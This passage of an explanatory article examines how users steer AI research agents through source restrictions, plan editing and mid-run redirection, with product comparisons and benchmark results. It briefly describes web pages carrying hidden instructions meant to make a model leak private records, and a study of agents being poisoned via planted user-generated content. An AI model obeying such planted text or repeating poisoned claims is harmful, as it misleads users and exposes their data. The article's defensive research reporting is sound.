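# User control of autonomous research agents: source restrictions, plan editing and redirection during a run

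## How research agents work and where a user can steer them

A research agent is a language model that plans, searches, reads and writes a cited report with little or no human input after the request. Google and OpenAI sell this feature as Deep Research in Gemini and ChatGPT, while Anthropic's Claude and the search company Perplexity have a Research mode. A run is the whole process from the request to the finished report. It takes anywhere from a minute to half an hour and produces several pages.

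During a run, a research agent makes many decisions, such as what to look up, which sites to rely on and when to stop. Users can control some of these decisions in three ways. A source restriction is any user setting or instruction that limits where the agent may look or what it may cite. Plan editing means changing the research plan, the list of sub-questions or steps an agent proposes before it starts to search. Redirection is a user message that changes the goal, scope or sources of a run already under way.

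### The loop

Suppose a user asks whether heat pumps lower household energy bills in Britain. (A heat pump is an electric heating system that moves heat into a home from the air or ground outside, and so delivers more heat than the electricity it consumes.)

The agent first turns the request into a plan. For this question, most of the plan follows from comparing what a unit of heat costs from each system, ignoring standing charges. Heat from the pump costs E/S, where E is the unit price of electricity and S is the seasonal performance factor, which is the heat the pump delivers over a year divided by the electricity it uses. Heat from a gas boiler costs G/B, where G is the unit price of gas and B is the boiler's efficiency. The pump is cheaper to run when S is greater than B × E/G. If electricity costs four times as much as gas and the boiler is 90% efficient, S has to exceed 3.6. So the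 agent needs to find out what households pay for the two fuels, how well pumps perform in real British homes, and how efficient the boilers they replace are. It might well add sub-questions the user didn't ask, such as what installation costs and what grants are available.

Next the model writes a search query, perhaps "heat pump seasonal performance UK field trial", and sends it to a search tool, which returns a ranked list of results, typically with a title, web address and short extract for each. The model has not yet read any of the pages. It picks a few and passes their addresses to a fetch tool, which returns the text of each page, often shortened or stripped of its layout. Some systems combine searching and fetching in one tool, but it helps to distinguish them because an agent can find a page and then fail to open it.

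A model's working context is the text available to it each time it chooses its next step. It includes the user's request, the plan, the model's own notes and whatever the tools return. In Google's *Gemini Deep Research*, a session can take in hundreds of pages. Gemini keeps them in a context window of one million tokens (words or parts of words) and uses a retrieval system to look up earlier material. At each step, the model has to work from everything gathered so far, identify gaps and discrepancies, and weigh a fuller answer against computing cost and the user's waiting time.

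The agent then searches again, based on what it has read. If the results of a field trial turn out to depend heavily on the households' electricity tariff, for example, the next query may be about tariffs. Google's launch post, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, compares this to how a person browses, repeatedly finding something interesting and starting a new search from it. OpenAI trained its agent to work this way on difficult browsing tasks, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the model learned to plan a multi-step path and backtrack when necessary. Once the model judges that it has enough information, it writes the report. Gemini also critiques its own draft several times.

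A lead agent can run parts of the loop in parallel by giving sub-questions to other agents. Each agent does its own searches and page reads, and the lead agent combines the results. In Google's system, the model decides which sub-tasks can run at the same time and which must wait for an earlier result. The planner and the models doing the tasks share a common record, so one failure does not force the whole job to restart. OpenAI has introduced a similar approach outside its deep research feature. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 Pro gained multiple agents on 16 October 2026 that work on parts of a task in parallel, and users can open each finished part to see what the agent did. When work is divided this way, a site limit or a changed goal has to reach every agent that is still searching, including those already partway through a sub-question.

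### Where each control acts

The heat pump user wants official figures, so they limit the agent to the government's website, the site of the energy regulator Ofgem and that of the Energy Saving Trust, an advice charity. This restriction acts on retrieval, somewhere between the query and the page read. It leaves the agent's questions as they were and changes what the agent can find in answer to them. If the best field trial sits on a university's website, the agent may go without it. (How strictly a system enforces the list varies; in ChatGPT a single switch turns it from a limit into a preference.)

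Plan editing happens before the first query. The user deletes the proposed plan's lines on grants and installation costs, since the question was about bills, and adds one on electricity tariffs. Each deleted line removes a branch of searching. Correcting a misreading at this stage also wastes the least work, because the agent has not yet started searching. Plan editing is possible only if the agent writes out its plan and waits for the user's response. OpenAI's first agent planned during the run and gave the user nothing to approve.

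At that stage, ChatGPT users had clarification questions, in which the agent asks what the user wants. *The UX of Deep Research* (Benson, 2025) describes the sequence as of April 2025. The system usually asked its questions right after the request, then did the research, and in Benson's experience never asked another question partway through. Clarification gives the user a say, but the agent picks the topics. A user concerned about tariffs has to volunteer that concern unless the agent asks something that leads to it. Developers who call the research models directly do not get clarification questions by default. OpenAI's *Deep research* warns that the model simply starts on the input it receives.

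Halfway through the run, the user remembers that they live in a flat and narrows the question to flats. This is redirection, and it differs from the other two controls because the agent already has evidence gathered for the old question. Ofgem's unit prices still apply, since they are the same for flats and houses, but field trials in detached houses may not apply at all. The comparison itself may also have changed. If the flat has plain electric heaters instead of a gas boiler, both systems run on electricity, a unit of heat from the old heaters costs about E, and the heat pump is cheaper once S exceeds 1 rather than 3.6. An agent that keeps its notes and only replaces "houses" with "flats" could get this badly wrong. Starting again would avoid the problem but lose everything useful the agent had found.

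### Focus, reliability and trust

Each control could plausibly improve a report's focus, its reliability, or the reader's trust in it. Focus is how closely the report matches the scope and emphasis the user wanted. Reliability is whether its claims are true, supported by its citations, and based on sound sources. Trust is how much the reader believes the report. It should be calibrated, meaning high when the report is right and low when it is wrong.

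A research agent's report can stay on topic and still contain a serious error. In October 2026 the presenter Mikah Sargent asked four products what to know about fitting a heat pump in a home in Sacramento, including rebates, tax credits and what to ask installers. According to TWiT's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026), ChatGPT's deep research took four minutes, used seven sources and got the tax credit wrong in a way that would have misled the homeowner. Nothing in the article suggests that the report strayed from the question. ChatGPT's ordinary web search, which Sargent ran as a control, took two and a half minutes and got all the key rebate and credit facts right. This was one question with one result per product, and TWiT labels the article as AI-generated and human-reviewed, so the test cannot rank the products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2*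 had already noted that the risk of mistakes grows with the length of the generated text, and that targeted queries to a capable reasoning model are often more reliable in everyday use.

*Bug Report*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, shows the opposite case, from a period when users could not correct a run. The first poster had asked who was likely to form a government after an election and watched the agent research the 2021 election instead of the one in 2025. Another user was ten minutes into a run about the wrong person and described the result as an "amazing dossier on the wrong subject". Even if every sentence in that dossier was true and properly cited, it would have been useless to them.

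Even a careful reader can trust a report more than its reliability warrants. Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, observed that a reader can catch most hallucinations (statements the model has made up) by checking the references, but cannot easily spot what is missing, because a crucial detail may never have shown up in the agent's searches. Someone who follows every link in the heat pump report and finds that each one supports its sentence will reasonably become more confident in the report. If the agent never found the one field trial that pointed the other way, that extra confidence is misplaced. The report's tone is not much help either. At launch, OpenAI acknowledged that its agent could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

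### Which products offer which control

Google launched Deep Research in Gemini in December 2024, and from the start the agent drew up a multi-step plan that the user could revise or approve. OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with an agent that ran for 5 to 30 minutes and gave users no plan to edit and no way to redirect it during a run.

According to OpenAI, users have been able to interrupt a long-running ChatGPT query and add information without losing progress since 5 November 2025, nine months after Deep Research launched. In the company's example, someone searching for a bookshelf remembers that the wall is 72 inches wide and that they can't drill into it. Users clicked "Update" in the sidebar and typed the correction. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT* pointed out that this mattered most to people with a limited number of slow, expensive queries. Some accounts date the feature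 to a full year after launch. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* presents it as new in the update of 10 February 2026, when it was about three months old.

The February 2026 update added limits to specific websites, a plan the user can edit before the run, and the option to add new sources as well as new instructions when interrupting a run. That gave ChatGPT all three controls, and it still had them in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. In September, OpenAI also announced a version that users can steer as it runs, for ChatGPT Work and Codex, its workspaces for longer tasks. The announcement is in the mid-September copy of OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* but not in the late October copy, so the version's status is uncertain.

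| Product | Source restriction | Plan editing | Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Named websites, since February 2026; also files and connected apps | Since February 2026 | Since November 2025; sources too since February 2026 |
| Gemini | Kinds of source, such as Google Search, Gmail, Drive or uploaded files | Since launch in December 2024 | None documented up to July 2026 |
| Claude | By request in the prompt | None documented as of June 2026 | None documented as of June 2026 |
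| Perplexity | Kinds of source, since early 2025 at the latest | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Gemini's controls all come before the research starts. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, the user picks sources, can deselect Google Search to keep the agent off the open web, edits the plan and presses a start button. The only instruction after that is to wait, usually five to ten minutes. Google added Gmail, Drive and Chat as possible sources on 5 November 2025 (*Gemini Deep Research can now connect to your Gmail*, 2025), the same day ChatGPT users got their interrupt button. From September 2025 to July 2026, Google's *Release Notes* for the Gemini app list nothing about redirecting a research run. Developers get somewhat more control over the plan, because Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* lets them send it back for changes repeatedly before approving it.

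Anthropic gives Claude's users fewer settings. Research requires web search to be on, and Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* otherwise suggests steering by prompt, for example by telling Claude which internal source to draw on. Anthropic's *When should I use web search, extended thinking, and Research?* advises users who want to steer Claude more to use ordinary web search instead of Research, and to keep Research for jobs of five or more tool calls.

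Perplexity's setting is called Focus. Gomez explains in the Perplexity help page *What is Focus?* that the user chooses a kind of source at the start of a thread and that all follow-up questions stay within it. Codecademy's *Intro to AI Research with Perplexity* lists the choices in 2026 as Web, Academic, Social and Finance. Those four categories give much coarser control than a list of addresses. The heat pump user could choose academic papers over forum posts, but could not admit Ofgem while excluding a boiler manufacturer's blog, which ChatGPT's site list would allow.

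## What a source restriction restricts

Source restrictions differ most in what happens when the agent tries to retrieve a page the user has excluded. With a hard filter, the search or reading tool blocks the request, so the page never reaches the model. A user who sets a soft preference is only asking the system to favour certain sources, and the system or the model may still use others. A ChatGPT user who wants only official figures has to check which kind of restriction is on.

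### Five forms of restriction

An allowed list names the only websites the agent may use. ChatGPT users enter theirs under "Manage sites", and developers can attach one to the search tool. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude decides when to search, and Anthropic's API (the interface through which other programs use the model) runs the search and returns the results. The list takes effect at the API, outside the model, so the agent can't get a page from another site by rewording its query. The agent still chooses its queries, which permitted pages to use and what to write about them.

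The fetch tool, which opens pages, needs its own list because developers set the allowed sites separately on each tool, according to Anthropic's *Server tools*. If they restrict only the search tool, the fetch tool can still open pages on other sites. Anthropic's *web fetch tool* describes a rule that limits this somewhat: the tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, quotes Anthropic's reason for the rule, which is to reduce the risk of data leaking out. But without a fetch list, Claude could still open an address that the user pasted into the request, even if the search list excludes its site. If the fetch tool has a list and the page's site isn't on it, Claude gets an error message and continues the run.

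Using the same list for both tools can also cause problems. Anthropic's search tool accepts entries with a path, such as example.com/blog, but its fetch tool checks only the domain, so an entry with a path never matches. An agent with that entry on both tools can find the blog's posts but can't open them. The two controls differ even more in versions of Claude's desktop app that run on another company's servers. There, according to Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch*, search depends on the company that supplies the model, while a network allowlist governs fetching.

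A blocked list names sites the agent may not use and leaves the rest of the web open. The same tools enforce it, but it keeps out only the sites the user thought to list. Blocking one boiler manufacturer's blog leaves other manufacturers' blogs available, along with any site that has copied the blocked one. OpenAI's *Web search* gives a limit of 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains. According to the software library maker TanStack, Perplexity's search filter takes up to 20 entries, which must be all allowed or all blocked. Anthropic also rejects a request that has both lists. OpenAI's sample code combines them, allowing five medical sites and blocking Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, although the allowed list already excludes those three.

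In the OpenAI forum thread *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported finding blocked sites among the sources in 13 of 213 test calls, and counted 5 or 65 in other batches. This is weak evidence of a fault, because another user could not reproduce the problem and the developer did not see it again in two or three further runs. Developers can check for themselves, since OpenAI's tool can return every address the model consulted as well as the ones it cited.

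A soft preference leaves the whole web open. ChatGPT offers one as the option "Prioritize these sites, but allow full-web search". OpenAI doesn't explain whether the search tool ranks those sites higher or the model is just told to favour them. A request in the prompt is also a soft preference, even if the user writes "use only Ofgem" or pastes in a list of trusted sites, as in one Icelandic test. Such requests are the only source control documented for Claude's Research mode. They depend on the model to follow them, since nothing blocks it from opening an excluded page.

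A closed corpus is a fixed collection of documents that the agent uses in place of the open web. The restriction works by leaving the agent without a web tool. Gemini users can set this up by deselecting Google Search and leaving only their uploaded files. The agent can then search the files repeatedly, but it can't follow a reference to a document outside the collection. Developers use the agent's tools setting, where web search, page reading and code execution are on by default, and can narrow or widen that selection by naming particular tools. Google's sample code lists only File Search, the tool for uploaded documents, but its prompt is to compare a company's annual report with current web news. Either naming File Search leaves the web tools on, or the agent can't complete that task. A developer who needs a closed corpus should test whether the agent can still reach the web.

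Turning off web search may be the only hard limit on sources that Google offers in Gemini. In *How to enable domain filtering in Gemini search grounding?*, a post on Google's developer forum, Tian_Zhh asked how to limit results to certain domains and was told that the standard search feature did not support it. The exchange is undated, so Google may have added a filter since. OpenAI's cache-only mode still searches web pages, but it uses stored copies, so it limits how fresh the pages are but not which sites they come from.

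The fifth form is connected private or licensed data. ChatGPT can read a user's Google Drive or SharePoint files and, for subscribers, financial databases such as FactSet and PitchBook. The user's own permissions and subscriptions determine what the agent can open, and in workplace accounts administrators can control which apps people may connect. Deep research can read from these apps but can't change anything in them. Connecting a database doesn't remove other sources, so the public web stays available unless the user restricts it. Using private data and the web in one run is risky because a web page can contain hidden instructions meant to make the model give away private records. OpenAI advises developers to search the web and look up private data in separate requests.

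### The allowed list as a set

Suppose the heat pump user's allowed list has two entries, gov.uk and ofgem.gov.uk. (The Energy Saving Trust is left off to keep the example short.) A page's host is the part of its address that names the site, such as www.gov.uk. Write L for the list and h(p) for the host of page p. OpenAI and Anthropic both count an entry as covering its subdomains, so the agent may cite only pages in the set

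P(L) = { p : for some d in L, either h(p) = d or h(p) ends in "." followed by d }

Without the dot, fakegov.uk would count as part of gov.uk. A blocked list B permits every page outside P(B).

The Ofgem entry is redundant because ofgem.gov.uk is already a subdomain of gov.uk. The gov.uk entry allows more sites than the user probably intended, including the website of every local council with a gov.uk address. If the user had copied www.gov.uk from the browser, that entry would cover only that host and its subdomains. The list would then exclude the council websites and need the separate Ofgem entry, and the agent would lose access to the many official PDF reports that the government stores at assets.publishing.service.gov.uk.

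With the original two entries, four documents about heat pumps fare like this:

| Document | Host | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a trial that the government commissioned | assets.publishing.service.gov.uk | Yes |
| Boiler lobby group's response to a government consultation | www.gov.uk | Yes |
| Newspaper article quoting Ofgem's electricity price | The newspaper's own site | No |
| University's field trial of heat pumps in British homes | A site ending in .ac.uk | No |

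The restriction allows the lobby group's consultation response because a department published it, but departments publish responses to show what people told them, whether or not they agree. If the agent uses the group's figure for heat pump performance, the report will cite a government address for it. The restriction excludes the newspaper article even though its price comes from Ofgem. This matters little, since the agent can get the same price from Ofgem.

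Losing the university trial could matter much more, because the comparison depends on the seasonal performance factor S and the trial may be the best measurement of it. The filter checks only where a document is hosted, not who wrote it or whether it is correct and current, so it would allow the same PDF if a government department put it on gov.uk. Adding ac.uk to the list would allow the trial, but also every student dissertation on a university server.

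### Facts the model remembers

A filter controls what the tools return, but the model can also use what it learned in training. The heat pump calculation, for example, needs the efficiency of a gas boiler, and a model can write "90%" without looking it up. By default, OpenAI's model chooses whether to search, though developers can require it to. Anthropic says Claude answers directly when a request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts. Neither company's site list applies when the model answers without searching.

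*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how much search agents already know by testing them without any tools on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions meant to require long browsing. The best model, MiniMax M2.5, still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Although this scoring is generous, the result means that a search agent's correct answer is poor evidence that it found the answer by searching.

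The researchers also found that more than half of the agents' queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had retrieved. When a search returned a document supporting the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. For the heat pump user, this means the agent may start with a performance figure from the model's training data and search gov.uk for a page that agrees with it. The citation would satisfy the filter, but the training data behind the figure could include the manufacturers' blogs the user wanted to avoid.

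If a badly chosen site list doesn't contain the answer, a user can't assume that the agent will do at least as well as the model would from memory. The researchers tested something close to this with BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed library of labelled documents. They removed every document that supported the right answer and left the irrelevant ones and the near misses. The six models averaged 26.1% with no tools but only 6.2% when they searched this library. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%. So the agents missed answers they could have produced without searching. An ordinary site list would probably do less damage, since this library was full of documents that looked relevant and weren't.

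The researchers wrote the LiveBrowseComp benchmark to separate searching from remembering. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published within the 90 days before they built it. The facts come from regularly updated records of news events, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes, and the researchers filtered out major stories that a model might have picked up anyway. Without tools, all eleven models they tested scored below 2%. With search, the models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. Scores dropped by 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2, the smallest drop, and by 36 for Seed 2.0, the largest. People using web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the models' lower scores. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both since superseded.

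How much the model's memory matters therefore depends on which fact the agent needs. Typical boiler efficiency figures have been published for years, and the model probably knows them. Ofgem changes its cap on energy prices every three months, so a remembered price is likely to be wrong, and the agent has to get the current one from a source.

### Search results the agent never opens

Even when a user limits an agent to a list of sites, the agent may cite a page without opening it, taking the claim from the short extract shown with the search result. The list ensures that the extract comes from a permitted site, but it can't make the agent check whether the extract is out of date or whether the next sentence on the page changes its meaning.

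*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studied this with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as which club a footballer plays for or who runs a company. The researchers knew both the outdated and current values, so they could tell when a model was giving old information. They first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. For each fact, they then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten search results, including a page with the current value.

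In one test, the model was asked on 8 August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It limited its own search to paypal.com, got 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an old article on the company's site. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. A strict allowed list containing only paypal.com would have permitted all of this.

Given identical search results, the share of cases where a model opened no pages ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b. Luna opened none in 9.9% of these cases but in 53.6% when it used its own search, so whether a model opens pages depends on the search setup as well as the model. Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model had opened and cited a page. Citations that contradicted the answer were also more common with snippets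 alone (6.4% compared with 2.3%).

Those comparisons could partly reflect which facts the models chose to look up. A more direct test used 50 claims about sport. When gemma-4-31b had to find the right page among the search results, it endorsed the outdated claim 14 times, each time without opening any page. When the researchers put the right page in the prompt, gemma-4-31b made no such errors. Qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 errors in 49 to 8 in 49.

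Walters and colleagues then examined three of the models to see why having the page doesn't always help. They gave each model a note naming a player's old club and a current Wikipedia page naming the new one, then measured how strongly the model favoured each club at successive layers of its network. When qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b answered wrongly, they favoured the new club at first but switched to the old one in the final layers. A model can therefore take in the right evidence from a permitted page and still give the old answer, although the misleading note means this was not a pure test of memory.

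Most of these prompts asked for a single fact, and a research agent writing a long report may read more carefully. *DailyReport* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives call counts that suggest how much agents read varies a lot. On everyday research tasks, GPT-5.4 with search tools averaged 31.6 searches and 18.8 page reads, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 9.4 searches and 2.8 page reads. Each search can return many results, so Gemini must have seen mostly snippets, although the counts don't show how many of its claims were based on them.

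### Source limits stated in the request

When the user writes a source limit into the request and no tool enforces it, the limit depends on the model following the instruction. *DailyReport*, a benchmark of 150 tasks based on trending topics and user comments from sites such as Reddit and Weibo, tests limits of this kind. Han and colleagues split each task into subtasks and wrote 3,546 scoring criteria for them. One of their nine categories of requirement, the scope constraint, covers limits on period, place, subject, policy or source. For example, a task asking for the Chinese universities in the 2026 QS top 100 limits the answer to one ranking in one year.

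A scope constraint is never a subtask by itself, because it has to limit something else the user asked for. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the agent's response and scores each subtask 1, 0.5 or 0 for following the instructions. It agreed with the researchers' final verdicts on 96.5% of 300 sampled subtasks, while human annotators working alone agreed on 88.4%.

The 17 systems' average scores for instruction following ranged from 0.917 for Grok 3's deep research to 0.989 for GPT-5.4 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. These averages pool every category of requirement, so they don't show how often a system would follow a restriction such as "official sources only". An agent that ignored every source limit could still score well if few tasks contained one. The judge also evaluates only the finished response, so it can compare the citations with the limit but can't detect whether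 the agent read an excluded page and used its contents without citing it.

Following the request also doesn't guarantee accuracy. OpenAI's o3 deep research scored 0.967 for instruction following but 0.616 for factuality. Its claims matched the references it cited fairly well, at 0.858, but those references scored only 0.550 for factual reliability. A well-chosen site list might help, since the agent's choice of sources was a larger problem than how faithfully it reported them.

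## Whether restricted sources make reports more reliable

A user who limits an agent to official sites usually expects the report to contain fewer mistakes. That expectation depends on four premises:

1. Weak sources cause errors in reports.
2. The user can name better ones.
3. The agent will keep to the sources the user names.
4. Whatever the agent misses by ignoring other sources matters less than the errors it avoids.

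Experiments strongly support the claim that weak sources cause errors. But users have a limited ability to name better sites, and agents often use sources outside the user's list when no tool enforces it. Restricting sources also reduces coverage, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a badly sourced answer does compared with no answer.

### How much damage one bad document does

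*DRNOISE* (2026) added a single false document to a collection, and changed nothing else, to test whether a bad source causes errors. In each of its 100 tasks, no document states the right answer outright, so the agent has to work it out from records. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier, while the added document, a short trade-press review, names the wrong one.

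When a false document was added, Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 96.3% correct to 26.0%, GPT-5.4 from 81.7% to 15.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%. On most of the tasks they had previously solved, the models now gave the document's exact false answer. GPT-5.4 still found at least one true record in every run with the false document, but it searched less, 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and collected a complete set of records in only 16 tasks, down from 45. Given all the records and the false document directly in its prompt, it got 91 of 100 right. So GPT-5.4 could usually tell that the document was wrong when it had all the records, and much of its drop in accuracy came from ending the search too soon.

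Full research reports are also vulnerable to misleading sources. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested systems including Gemini Deep Research. When the researchers added one misleading document to the evidence, an average of 54.7% of reports endorsed its false conclusion, compared with none when they left the evidence unchanged.

A closed or official collection is not necessarily safe. *DRNOISE* ran entirely inside a fixed library of documents, and one false document was enough to ruin the results. It also tested the false claim in different forms. As a hedged, anonymous forum post, the claim misled GPT-5.4 on 54.3% of the tasks the model could otherwise solve, compared with 84.0% as a trade review and 82.7% as an official audit report. Excluding forums therefore removes the less persuasive falsehoods. A wrong figure in an official-looking document, such as the boiler lobby group's consultation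 response on gov.uk, could do more damage.

A general instruction to verify the evidence also raised GPT-5.4's score, from 12 to 28 out of 100. Replacing one set of records with a document that plainly stated the right answer raised the score to 63, even though the false document was still there. Making sure the agent finds a good, direct source may therefore matter as much as excluding bad ones. A user could do that by uploading a file or naming a preferred site, without blocking the rest of the web.

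Sites that anyone can write on carry an extra risk because someone can plant false material there. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that, in simulations, text planted on such pages often reached research agents, which then repeated it in their reports. Rewording the question gives little protection, since agents kept retrieving the same few pages for different questions on a topic. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's research model. Gemini users would therefore gain more from blocking these sites, but Gemini's documented controls don't let them do it.

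### Unsuitable sources and misreported ones

A site list can address only one of the two main problems with citations, which is that the source may be the wrong kind for the question. It can't stop a report from misstating what a source says. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *Verified Misguidance*. They gave 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models with web search and checked 761,495 citations against the cited pages. They use "verified misguidance" to mean a citation to a real, working page that still misleads.

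The researchers found that 27.1% of citations came from an unsuitable type of source. Suitability depended on the subject as well as the publisher, so a personal blog could be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. The true figure is probably higher, since the researchers could download the pages behind only 63% of the citations and forums were especially likely to block downloads. Separately, 30.6% of citations distorted their source, usually because the page didn't support the attached claim at all. GPT-4o-mini made these judgements, which agreed well with those of human annotators.

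Unsuitable sources and misreporting occurred almost independently, so roughly half of all citations had neither fault. If a perfect site list removed every unsuitable source and changed nothing else, that share would rise to about 69%, because the models would still misreport the source in the other 31%.

Models that chose better sources also tended to report them less faithfully. GPT-5 took only 8.0% of its citations from unsuitable sources but distorted 42.3% of its citations, while Claude Haiku took 30.1% from unsuitable sources and distorted 12.3%. This compares different models, so it doesn't show that restricting one model to good sources would make it distort more. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tests this more directly, although on a model small enough to run on a personal device. The model's citations improved when it was given more of each source to read, but not when the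 researchers supplied the correct sources. With 400 characters from each source, the cited source supported 45% of claims when the agent found its own sources and 37% when the researchers supplied them. With 1,500 characters, the figure was 58% either way.

A short list of allowed sites might help indirectly if it left the agent with fewer pages to keep track of. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links mostly worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy got worse as the models searched more. That test varied the amount of searching, though, and an agent with a short list may search the same few sites more often.

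### Picking better sites

The most detailed evidence on whether people can tell good sources from bad comes from *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The service was preparing to reopen before a referendum, set for 29 August 2026, on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the EU.

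The researchers had Google's Gemini models answer 287 questions twice, once from a closed corpus of about 670 articles that the service's contributors had written between 2011 and 2013, and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers, 262 from the corpus and 187 from the web, and produced 551 evaluations. They marked each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as factual accuracy, and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

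The students flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers (65 of 187). Of the 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthy sources and 23 for irrelevant ones. Web answers cited 5.8 sources on average, so the students flagged about 10% of all citations. In their comments, they most often complained that a source was partisan (17 comments), that it was an opinion piece (16), or that the answer should have cited the primary source instead (15).

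Only 6% of corpus answers had a flagged source, but the two figures aren't comparable. The corpus articles had already passed editorial review, so the students could flag them only as outdated, not as slanted.

People who know a subject can evidently find sources they object to, but it is less clear that they would agree with one another. Only 82 of the 449 answers had two or more student reviewers, and two students both flagged a source in just six of those. A site list also requires people to name good websites in advance, which is harder than judging a page after reading it.

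Choosing whether to allow a whole site is difficult when it publishes both reporting and opinion, as the news portal Vísir does. In a 2024 survey, 61% of the Icelandic public considered Vísir politically independent. The students flagged it eight times, but every complaint about trustworthiness concerned an opinion piece by a member of the public, which Vísir publishes separately from its own reporting. A user who allows the site gets these pieces along with the reporting, and excluding it removes both.

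Even a carefully made list can omit important sources. The prompt for the web answers included nearly 100 trusted domains, taken from the ratings of an Icelandic fact-checking project. The list leaves out RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. If the list had been a hard filter, it would have kept RÚV out of every answer. The students flagged 10% of the citations to the fact-checking project's own website, which was no better than average.

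Users can rely less on their own judgement by borrowing other institutions' standards. The Japanese benchmark in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses an allowed list of 1,397 domains built from four kinds of outside vetting: web suffixes that the registry gives only to verified organisations, membership of the national newspaper association, stock exchange listings, and repeated use as a reference on Japanese Wikipedia. This vetting makes publishers accountable but not disinterested, so a British list built the same way would again allow boiler manufacturers as sources for the heat pump user's report.

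### Keeping the agent to the list

The Icelandic researchers also measured how much a soft preference in the prompt changes what the model cites. They ran the 287 questions twice more through Gemini 3 Pro with web search, once with the usual prompt and once without its section on choosing sources, and got 549 answers from the 574 requests. Domains on the trusted list received 12% of 1,330 citations without that section and 21% of 1,183 with it.

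That is a small effect for such a long list, but the other 79% didn't all violate the prompt, which told the model to prefer the listed sites and allowed other reputable sources where the list fell short. An off-list page could also be sound. However, the prompt also told the model to choose the listed sites over blogs and opinion columns, and the students still found plenty of both among the web answers' sources. This is better evidence that the model didn't follow instructions.

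A stricter request may work better, but it isn't reliable either. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) included 13 tasks with instructions to use only a narrow set of sources. OpenAI's o3 deep research averaged 55.5 out of 100 on them, Gemini 3.1 Pro's deep research 47.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 with web search 38.1. These scores combine several things, including calculation and formatting, so they don't measure how often agents broke the rule.

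In one task, Claude was asked to reassign delivery riders in India using only the authorised material, but its answer cited a Chinese datasheet for an electronic component and two questions on the programming site Stack Overflow about reading data files. Claude may have come across the Stack Overflow pages while trying to open the files it had received. All the links led to real pages, so checking that they worked would not have revealed the violation.

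### What the closed corpus cost in coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that the permitted sources can answer, or the share of the relevant evidence that they contain. In the Icelandic study, web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, compared with 48.5% for corpus answers. Students reviewed both answers for 179 questions. Only the web answer succeeded on 82 of these, and only the corpus answer succeeded on 8.

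When the corpus failed, it was usually because it had nothing on the subject. In 87% of the evaluations where a corpus answer didn't address the question, the answer included a statement that the service's material was insufficient. This is much better for the reader than a confident guess. But the prompt for corpus answers had told the model to state when the articles weren't enough, so a research agent without that instruction might behave differently.

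These refusals also pulled down the corpus answers' marks on other criteria. When Einarsson and colleagues counted only the evaluations where the answer had addressed the question, several comparisons reversed:

| Share of evaluations meeting the criterion | Web, all | Corpus, all | Web, question addressed | Corpus, question addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually accurate | 80.7% | 71.0% | 85% | 89% |
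| Publishable with minor edits | 67.3% | 52.4% | 72% | 87% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 78.9% | 85.4% | 81% | 92% |

The difference in accuracy between the last two columns is small enough to be chance, but the corpus lead on publishability is too large for that. Corpus answers also scored higher on source relevance (78% compared with 65%). But the two columns cover different questions. The corpus answers are for questions that the old articles covered, which may have been easier. So the reversal shows that the corpus gave good answers when it had the material, but it is much weaker evidence that the corpus would do better than the web on the same questions.

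A rough calculation puts coverage and source quality on one scale. Of the 187 web answers, 122 had no flagged source, and about 93% of those addressed the question. The share of questions that got a web answer with no flagged source was therefore about

122/187 × 0.93 ≈ 0.61

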